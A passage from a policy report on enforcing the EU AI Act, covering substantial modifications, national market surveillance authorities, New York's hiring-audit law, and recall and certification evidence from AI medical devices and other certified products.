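Unplanned changes are harder to classify. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, relates the problem to an old philosophical puzzle about when a repeatedly repaired object stops being the same object. His example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider repeatedly retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and it introduces a new way of explaining decisions. Meanwhile, the hospital's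 engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision.

Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that this is still the certified system. Many clinicians disagree, because the explanations for different patients have become nearly identical and are useless in conversations with families. The example is hypothetical, but each change is realistic.

The Act does not settle the dispute. Under Article 3, an unplanned change is substantial if compliance "is affected" or the intended purpose changes. The preamble is broader, covering a change that "may affect" compliance. The provider could argue that its fairness constraints improved compliance. Treating improvements as substantial gives providers a reason to delay repairs, but exempting them lets the provider decide what counts as an improvement, even though a change that helps older patients may harm younger ones.

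Ferrario proposes a stricter test. A system remains the same only if its function, the requirements that define proper working, and the level at which it meets those requirements all stay constant. By this test, the triage system became a new one when the provider added the fairness constraints and explanations, unless the provider had planned for them. An advantage of this test is that everyone must state in advance what proper working means.

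However, the test has a weakness because it combines many measurements into one overall level. Suppose one patient in six is over 70. If accuracy falls by ten percentage points for this group and rises by two points for everyone else, overall accuracy does not change. An assessor who looked only at the combined figure would conclude that the system was unchanged, even though older patients were much worse off. Separate limits for each group would avoid this.

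Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower accuracy by half a point, the total loss is five points, but engineers who compare each version only with the one before may think each loss is harmless. They should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the assessment. The wording of Article 3 supports this, since it refers to what the provider planned in the initial assessment.

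Only a change to the system itself can count as a substantial modification, so no new assessment is due if the labour market shifts and the ranking tool gets worse without an update. The provider must still correct the tool if it no longer meets the requirements, but the problem is likely to be found only through the provider's own monitoring, a complaint or an official check.

Ferrario also points out that the Act contains no criterion for deciding whether copies of a stand-alone system count as the same system. The provider in his example had sold licences to twelve institutions. If one hospital discovers a dangerous fault, someone has to decide whether the other eleven have the same system and need the same correction. The ranking tool presents the same difficulty, because each employer may have its own settings and some may buy the tool from a reseller under another name. Ferrario recommends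 that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test and report performance in a standard form, so that authorities can compare versions and copies.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's responsibilities. If the hospital's changes were substantial, it would have to carry out a conformity assessment, but it might not know it had this duty.

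These controls do not apply to systems for private customers that were placed on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Providers therefore have no duty under the Act to monitor these systems or report incidents. The performance of an old ranking tool could drift for years without the Act requiring its provider to check.

### Expiry and official intervention

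Certificates from notified bodies expire after four or five years, so the systems they cover must be reassessed at least occasionally. Most Annex III systems go through internal control instead, which produces no certificate. The firm with the ranking tool, for example, must keep its declaration of conformity up to date but has no deadline for reassessing the tool if it doesn't change. Control of these systems therefore depends heavily on the market surveillance authorities.

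According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can examine providers' documentation, datasets and source code, carry out remote monitoring, order corrections to a system, and impose penalties. They can examine source code only when other checks have not been enough. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can give the provider a short deadline to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, which partly makes up for hazards that the standards miss.

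The AI Office has similar powers, and some additional ones, over the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company cooperates, and it must publish its decisions with the companies' names. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to reply, and a widely used tool could process many thousands of people in that time.

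Anyone who has grounds to believe that a firm has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission calls such complaints "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement. However, people have difficulty finding out why a system decided against them, which will limit the number of complaints. The Commission gave this difficulty as one reason for assessing systems before sale.

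### How far the authorities have got

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate authorities. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an overview of public documents. The overview attributes the delays to disputes between agencies over their powers, slow legislation and national politics. In France, discussions over who should do what reportedly lasted months.

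By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight countries (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). In a copy of the list from around that time, three of the eight were still awaiting a final national decision.

In the latest full count by country, which the Future of Life Institute updated on 17 June 2026, nine member states had both kinds of authority in place. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had none of these.

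Later reports are mixed. Poland's lower house had passed its law by then, and Germany's cleared the upper house in July. In Austria, the opposition Green party, Grüne (2026), complained on 30 July that the government had still not named an authority or presented a bill. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported on 6 August that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. This conflicts with the June count, which lists Denmark as complete based on a law in force since August 2025. One possible explanation is that the law did not cover all the duties that took effect in August 2026.

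*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gave a much higher figure on 1 September, of 41 market surveillance authorities among 72 bodies in 30 countries. The figure is higher because the database counts individual bodies, including some outside the EU, not because of sudden progress. Ireland alone has designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. The database also describes Austria's model as centralised around an advice desk at the broadcasting regulator, although according to the Greens, the country had no authority a month earlier.

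The delay in designating market surveillance authorities also weakens the protection of fundamental rights. All 27 countries have named the bodies responsible for this protection, such as equality and data protection authorities, but under the Digital Omnibus these bodies now request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. If a country has not designated one, an equality body that suspects a hiring tool is discriminatory may have nobody to ask for the documents.

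Enforcement will also depend on member states giving the designated authorities adequate resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. There appears to be no published count of how many of the authorities' staff can test an AI system. Uuk reports that member states compared their first experiences of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026. They have a year to prepare before the Annex III duties begin.

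### New York's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under this law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or how it scores them, across sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses such a tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

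Local Law 144 sets no minimum audit result, so it lets employers keep using a tool that selects women half as often as men, though they may be breaking discrimination law. Legislators relied on publicity to pressure employers, which can only work if employers post the audits.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13.

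The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used any automated tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to disclose that decision. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders cannot tell whether a firm is exempt or breaking the law.

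Discretion may also have affected which results became public. Nearly all the published audits reported between-group ratios above 0.8, the level below which a ratio is traditionally a warning sign in US hiring. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or judged themselves exempt.

Providers have similar discretion over the AI Act's exceptions for Annex III systems, but they have to register an exempted system and document their reasons, so an authority can at least find out which systems were exempted. The Digital Omnibus slightly weakened this safeguard by removing the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration, so an authority now has to request them.

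The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints for enforcement and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, three-quarters did not reach the right department.

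The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. They could not prove all of these, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give, but the difference suggests that the department had not checked thoroughly. Receiving only two complaints in a city of more than eight million people was not evidence that employers were following the law.

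### Inspections assigned by chance

A study of workplace safety shows what more active enforcement can achieve. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit dangerous workplaces, often after an accident. Inspected workplaces may then look worse than others because they were already more dangerous, or seem to improve after a visit only because a bad year is often followed by a more normal one.

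Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided both problems in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-risk industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They took injury figures from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' safety logs, which employers might keep more carefully after an inspection.

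Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries, in medical care and lost wages, fell 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Toffel and Johnson also worked on the American study of OHSAS 18001 certificates, which found a larger reduction in injuries, of 20%. The inspection result is more convincing because inspections were assigned at random, whereas firms chose whether to seek a certificate.

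New York and California differ too much to compare directly. California's inspectors could see an unguarded machine, and employers there already paid for injuries through insurance. Nobody measured whether discrimination in New York rose or fell, so better enforcement might have produced more published audits without making hiring fairer. The California study also measured only inspected workplaces, not whether other employers made theirs safer for fear of a visit.

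Still, the two cases suggest that authorities should look for violations themselves rather than wait for complaints. For high-risk AI, the random retests that would help keep notified bodies honest could also cover systems that providers assess themselves, including those for which they claim an exception. Unlike complaints, these retests would show how common violations are. They would also be the only outside examination that providers under internal control could regularly expect.

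Random checks deter firms only if the consequences are serious enough. Suppose an authority examines one system in twenty each year, and a small firm with a turnover of €2 million neglects its monitoring. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a small provider is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so this firm would pay at most €60,000. With a 5% chance of an inspection, the expected fine is at most €3,000 a year, and proper monitoring could easily cost more. The authority's power to take the product off the market is a much stronger threat, provided the firm believes the authority will use it.

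## What the record of certified medical AI shows

Regulators have reviewed medical AI products before sale for three decades, so the record of these products is the closest existing test of the AI Act's approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised since 1995. The list had 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also records recalls, so researchers can check whether products authorised on weaker evidence were recalled more often.

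About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, and as of September 2026 none used generative AI. The record is therefore a better guide to software that marks suspicious spots on a scan than to a ranking tool built on a language model.

### What reviewers ask for in the US and the EU

Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of US law. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of the 903 AI devices listed by August 2024, or 97%, had taken this route.

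The manufacturer compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already lawfully on sale. The FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts this with premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is safe and effective independently of any other product. Only two of the 903 devices had gone through premarket approval.

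Under 510(k), a manufacturer often needs no data from patients. The FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance document, lists four situations in which it may need them:

- the new device is for a different disease or group of patients
- its technology differs from the predicate's
- laboratory and other non-clinical tests cannot settle whether the two are equivalent
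- a new or increased risk has come to light with the predicate

A comparison of this kind can pass a weakness from one product to the next. If nobody tested the predicate on patients, a new device can match it and still be of unknown value. Windecker and colleagues add that the FDA's rules allow a manufacturer to use a device as a predicate even after a voluntary recall. The review is still more than a formality. The average 510(k) file now exceeds 1,000 pages, and the FDA has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976.

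In the EU, a medical device needs a CE marking. Until May 2021, manufacturers certified low-risk (class I) devices themselves, while a notified body had to audit devices in class II and above, including their validation results. The AI Act has a similar split between internal control and outside assessment. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) examined 100 CE-marked AI products in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* and found 32 in class I and 53 in class IIa, but could not determine the class of the other 15. Similar products, such as tools that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes had different classes, so one firm had certified its own product while a competitor had gone through an audit.

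The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the old rules in May 2021, requires clinical evidence and continued monitoring for every AI product. Van Leeuwen and colleagues expected it to move most imaging software into class IIa or IIb, which a notified body must assess. But the evidence manufacturers submit is not public. The FDA publishes at least a summary for most devices, which is why the studies of recalls come from the United States.

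### Recalls among 950 devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. In a recall, the manufacturer may take a device back or correct it where it is. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Faulty diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

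About 43% of the recall events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the difference arises because most AI devices are recent, and one authorised in 2023 had no time for a late recall before the study ended. A survival analysis, which allows for this, still shows the highest risk in the first year, when an estimated 3.4% of devices had their first recall. The estimates for later years imply an annual risk of about 1.6% in the second and third years and 0.9% in the fourth and fifth. Many of the faults found so early were probably present when the FDA reviewed the device.

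Lee and colleagues then grouped the devices by the type of clinical validation mentioned in the FDA's summaries. A retrospective study tests a device on existing data, such as stored scans. In a prospective study, researchers plan the test and then collect data from new patients. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recall events each, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective study and 2.0 for those with a prospective one. The 3.4 average had a standard deviation of 5.1, so a few devices with many recalls probably raised it.

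The researchers also estimated that the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. If manufacturers recalled 3% of validated devices, this odds ratio would mean that they recalled about 8% of the others.

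Company type was even more strongly associated with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Large companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of units in use.

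The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. It gave no competing figures.

### A second look at nearly the same devices

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined recalls among the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 15 months. Lee and colleagues had counted 60 recalled devices on a list only slightly longer and three months newer, so the two teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

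Ren and colleagues modelled the time from authorisation to recall. For each device characteristic, they estimated a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of recall among devices with and without that characteristic. They examined more than 30 characteristics but had only 43 recalls, so some characteristics were bound to look important by chance. To guard against this, they used a Bayesian model built on the initial assumption that most characteristics hardly matter, which pulls weak associations towards zero.

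Devices whose FDA documents did not say whether a clinical study had taken place had a hazard ratio for recall of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52. According to the model, the true value has a 95% probability of being in this range, so the recall rate could be somewhat lower than for devices with a study or more than three times as high. The researchers reported an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Their list of factors that raised the risk did not include an explicit statement that no study had taken place, although one would expect this to matter at least as much as not saying whether there had been one.

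The differences are small in the model's estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware. If no safety problems had been reported, the probability of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing.

The gap had been much wider in the raw figures. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a study and 7.8% of those without. Much of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, above all whether a device included hardware. Devices with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) compared with pure software. Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for hardware, which may be one reason they found a stronger link.

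The second model may also understate the value of clinical studies because it controls for reports of problems after sale, and poor validation may lead to recalls partly through such reports. If an untested device misreads scans, hospitals complain and the manufacturer then recalls it, holding complaints constant will make the complaints look like the cause of the recall, rather than the lack of testing.

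The two studies cover largely the same products, so they cannot count as independent confirmation of each other. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, the number of patients in clinical trials influenced predictions more than any other factor. This finding is not independent confirmation either, because the tool was built on the data that Lee and colleagues had collected.

### Whether more demanding studies went with fewer recalls

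If clinical testing prevents recalls, the most demanding studies should prevent the most. Windecker and colleagues published counts that allow a rough check of this.

| Clinical performance study in the FDA's documents | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 193 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Prospective, including randomised trials | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Study reported, design not stated | 259 | 8 | 3.1% |
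| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| All devices | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |

Devices with a prospective study had about the same recall rate as devices with no study, and devices tested on stored data had a much lower rate than either. The prospective group had only four recalls among 53 devices, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. But the pattern is hard to explain if prospective studies themselves prevent recalls.

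A likelier explanation is that the type of study depends on the product. Software that reads images is easy to test on stored scans, and its maker can often fix it with an update. A device that monitors patients or sits inside the body may need a prospective study because more can go wrong. The FDA's guidance supports this explanation, since under it clinical data are needed mainly for devices that differ from their predicates. A comparison that ignores these differences will make clinical testing look less useful than it is.

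Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the first recall study, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Most devices that were never recalled had not undergone them either, which weakens the case that the lack of trials led to the recalls.

### Recalls measure attention as well as faults

Recalls, like the incident reports that the AI Act will require, depend on how many people use a device and how closely they watch it. Suppose two devices have the same fault, and each hospital has a 2% chance per year of noticing and reporting it. If 100 hospitals use the first device and five use the second, the chance of at least one report within a year is 87% for the first and about 10% for the second, so the second would look safer in the recall statistics.

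Some manufacturers may also fix faults through software updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count these updates. A company that tests its device thoroughly may keep monitoring it just as closely, and so recall it over a fault that a careless competitor would never detect. The recall statistics would then understate the benefit of testing.

Ren and colleagues linked the devices to US adverse event reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common type of problem among recalled devices concerned how people used them, including use that the manufacturer had not expected. Reports described such problems for 31 devices, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of these. A review of test results before sale is unlikely to reveal that radiographers will position patients differently from those in the test data, or that doctors will use a tool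 for a purpose it was not designed for. Prospective studies in ordinary hospitals are more likely to reveal these problems.

### The published evidence behind CE-marked products

Recalls show only failures that came to light. Another way to judge how strict a review was is to check how much evidence had been published about the products that passed it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of the 100 CE-marked radiology products on sale in April 2020 and found some for only 36. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for 173 products on sale in March 2023 and found studies for 66%.

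Both teams graded the evidence on a six-level scale. The first two levels cover whether the software works technically and how accurate it is by itself. The higher levels cover its effect on radiologists' diagnoses, treatment, patients' health and costs to society. The table gives the highest level each product had reached, with separate columns for the 85 products included in both years.

| Highest level of published evidence | All products, 2020 | All products, 2023 | The 85 products, 2020 | The 85 products, 2023 |
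|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Technical performance or accuracy | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| Effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

The last two columns show that the share of products with published evidence rose from 39% in 2020 to 81% three years later. All 85 products already had their CE marking in 2020, so for many of them the public evidence appeared only after they had gone on sale, and hospitals that bought them early had to trust the marking.

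A product with no published papers may still have been tested, since the manufacturer may have shown good results to a notified body without publishing them. For class I products, however, no notified body would have seen any results. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that not every product needs evidence from the higher levels. If software only measures the volume of a brain region that a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand, a good study of its accuracy may be enough.

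The quality of the evidence improved less than the quantity. About a quarter of the newer papers looked beyond accuracy and technical performance, much the same as before. The share with data from more than one hospital or centre rose from 30% in 2020 to 41%, but the share of prospective studies fell from 19% to 16%, and the share of papers that the vendor had not helped to fund or write fell from 49% to 45%. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance, but the figures rule out a large improvement in either share.

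Stricter rules may have reduced the number of new products reaching the market. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They attribute the decline partly to the Medical Device Regulation, which made certification longer and more expensive, and partly to a saturated market in which investors had lost interest. Nobody knows whether the products that never appeared would have helped or harmed patients.

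### How many devices have a registered trial

Registering a trial in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a bad result, because the researchers state publicly what they will measure. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for preregistered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

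Researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry. Only three had a trial whose main aim was to measure an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and about a quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants. In radiology, the researchers found trials for three of 1,059 devices.

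These numbers are probably too low. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they missed trials that manufacturers did not cite there, and they could not open every summary. Windecker and colleagues, who read the FDA's documents and did not require registration, had found prospective studies for 53 devices on a much shorter list. However, the count includes four retrospective studies, although the researchers describe the trials as prospective. Even if the true number were several times higher, most devices would still lack a registered trial.

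Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI with other medical devices, so they cannot tell whether the gap is specific to AI. They also stress that a lack of public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA monitors devices in ways that outsiders cannot see. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*) that 510(k) clearance means that a device is equivalent to an existing product, "not that using it makes patients better off".

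### What the record says about strictness

The recall studies modestly support the idea that reviewers should ask for evidence from patients. Devices without such evidence had more recalls in both datasets, but the link became weak and uncertain once researchers allowed for differences between products. These data do not show that prospective studies led to fewer recalls than retrospective ones, though the numbers are too small to rule it out.

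Recalls are most frequent in the first year, and much of the published evidence appears only once a product is in use. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective studies before sale or issuing clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. With clearances that lapse, patients would not have to wait years for a useful device, and a poor one would lose its clearance automatically. The AI Act's certificates also expire, but those for AI in medical devices can last up to five years, while half of the recalls in the second study happened within 15 months.

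### No comparison with unreviewed products

None of these studies can show whether review before sale is better than no review, because every product in them had passed review. Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the 903 devices with any that the FDA had not approved. Recall records also omit dangerous devices that reviewers stopped or that manufacturers fixed because they expected a review. Manufacturers recalled about 6% of the devices in the first study, but we cannot tell from the records whether the figure would have been 7% or 30% without review.

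Some medical AI has gone into use without this kind of review. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, offered its customers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A reviewer who had asked for a test at a hospital not involved in developing the model might have discovered this before Epic sold it. But this one case doesn't show that uncleared models perform worse than cleared ones. Researchers examined this model because so many hospitals used it, and some of the many cleared devices without a published study may perform just as badly.

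The best available comparison may be between products certified under Europe's old device classes. Before 2021, some manufacturers certified their own AI products while others had a notified body assess very similar ones. Researchers could follow matched pairs of these products and count the safety notices for each, much as others have compared ordinary devices approved in Europe and the United States. They would have to account for the number of hospitals using each product, and for firms that chose the lower class because they had less evidence to show. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had to request certificates from individual vendors because no public database existed. Such a study would also exclude products sold without any assessment, but it would compare the two routes that the AI Act now offers.

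## What the record of other certified products shows

Older certification schemes allow comparisons that medical AI does not. Researchers can compare products that passed a strict review with those that passed a lighter one, and products tested by outsiders with those vouched for only by their makers. They can also compare steam boilers before and after inspection became mandatory.

### Devices approved first in Europe or first in the US

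Manufacturers have often launched new medical devices in Europe before the US. Critics had long accused the European system of putting speed ahead of proof, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a report for cardiologists. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) examined whether the faster route was associated with more safety problems. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

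Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had alerts or recalls, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the US. After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because few US-first devices had alerts or recalls, but even its lower end is a 40% higher rate.

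The main weakness of this comparison is that companies chose where to launch first. A company with weak evidence had good reason to start in Europe, so part of the gap may come from differences in the devices rather than in the review. The sample could also favour the US group because it includes only devices with a CE marking, which leaves out any that failed in the US before reaching Europe.

The US route was not always strict either. According to TCTMD, 40% of the devices approved on both sides had gone through 510(k), the procedure that most AI devices use. The median gap between the two approvals was one month for these devices and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found that studies comparing the two US routes disagree about which has more recalls. This is unsurprising,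 since the FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

Differences in reporting are a further problem. A systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describes British data in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. The regulator's alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year, so the rise probably reflects better reporting more than worse devices. The review also mentions BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011), a comparison of EU and US recalls that the device industry paid for. BCG wrote that it could not compare absolute recall rates because nobody outside the manufacturers and notified bodies knew how many devices Europe had approved. The AI Act should make such comparisons easier, since providers must register Annex III systems in an EU database.

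The device study is still the best evidence that requiring more proof before sale is associated with fewer problems afterwards. But it compares two kinds of review, and the AI Act's third-party assessment resembles the European kind. Hwang also told TCTMD of other research in which European doctors hardly used new devices until trial results came out, which gave patients a second safeguard. An employer choosing a ranking tool will seldom have a trial to wait for, and may rely on the marking alone.

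### Certified software and its later flaws

Software is more like AI than a hip implant is, because its maker keeps changing it after certification. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as operating systems and network cameras. The vendor states what security the product offers and at what assurance level, and an accredited laboratory checks the claims, with more scrutiny at higher levels. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The scheme focuses on the vendor's development process, on the assumption that a sound process will usually produce a secure product. Much of the AI Act is based on the same assumption.

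In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that read the public documents for 5,356 certificates and matched the products with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public record of known security flaws. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. The program linked 362 of the products to at least one flaw.

If stricter evaluation works, products at higher assurance levels should have fewer or milder flaws. The number of flaws had practically no relation to the level, with a rank correlation of −0.02, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that a higher level always goes with fewer flaws. The average severity of the flaws fell as the level rose, with a correlation of −0.28. Two individual requirements, on vulnerability assessment and test coverage, had slightly stronger correlations, at −0.34 and −0.33. A correlation of −0.28 accounts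 for only about 8% of the variation in ranks, although Janovsky and colleagues call such links strong.

So a demanding evaluation may prevent some of the worst flaws without making flaws less common overall. That would be useful for AI too, but the evidence is only a correlation. Products evaluated at different levels do different jobs, and security researchers examine popular products most closely. The analysis also excludes smartcards, because their makers seldom report flaws to the database. It has no uncertified group for comparison, although the most common types of flaw resembled those that other researchers had found in open-source software.

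About 59% of the flaws became public only after the evaluation. The rest were already public when the product was certified, though the vendor may have fixed them by then. Vendors can make minor changes without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of the reports on such changes made after a new flaw was disclosed. One vendor had taken three years to fix three flaws that were public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and told users to keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the certified part of the product, and gave their reasons in a document that outsiders cannot read.

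A vendor can pass certification more easily by narrowing what the laboratory examines. In one case, the evaluation of a network camera assumed that no attacker could reach the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. The provider of a high-risk AI system can similarly narrow the assessment by how it words the system's intended purpose, although it must still consider foreseeable misuse.

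Shared components caused the most widespread failure. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. An Austrian provider's warning had gone to all EU member states in June, but it named only two specific products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, and the Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the cards. The program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. If many firms build high-risk systems on one general-purpose model, an authority that hears of a fault in the model will likewise need to identify every system that depends on it.

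As in Gujarat, the firm being examined pays the examiner. Janovsky and colleagues think this gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail, and they recommend tests that outsiders can repeat.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is much simpler. It certifies organisations that have five controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who has access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the list came from government specialists, who had studied attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

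Cyber Essentials has two levels, which resemble the AI Act's two routes. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last one year.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, tested whether the controls would work if firms applied them. The researchers drew 200 flaws at random from a public database and examined the networks of four small firms, including a hotel and a web developer. Of the 137 flaws that could affect at least one firm, the controls would fully mitigate 95, partly mitigate 40 and fail to mitigate 2. Nearly all the partial cases depended on a supplier issuing a fix. The official claim that the controls mitigate 99% of such flaws seems to count these partial cases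 as successes. The researchers also assumed almost perfect compliance and considered only attacks that criminals carry out remotely with common tools.

It is harder to tell whether certified organisations suffer fewer attacks. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British technology ministry (DSIT), cites insurance data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W gives a later figure of 92%, from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK minister Feryal Clark said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

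The figures are too weak to show that certification itself improves security. Organisations that seek a certificate may already take security more seriously, just as workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification were already safer. The insurance may also bias the figures. Certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million get cover at no extra cost, while uncertified ones presumably have to buy it, and those that expect trouble have more reason to do so. Neither figure separates the two levels of certificate, so the data cannot show whether outside testing adds anything to a questionnaire, which is the comparison most relevant to the AI Act.

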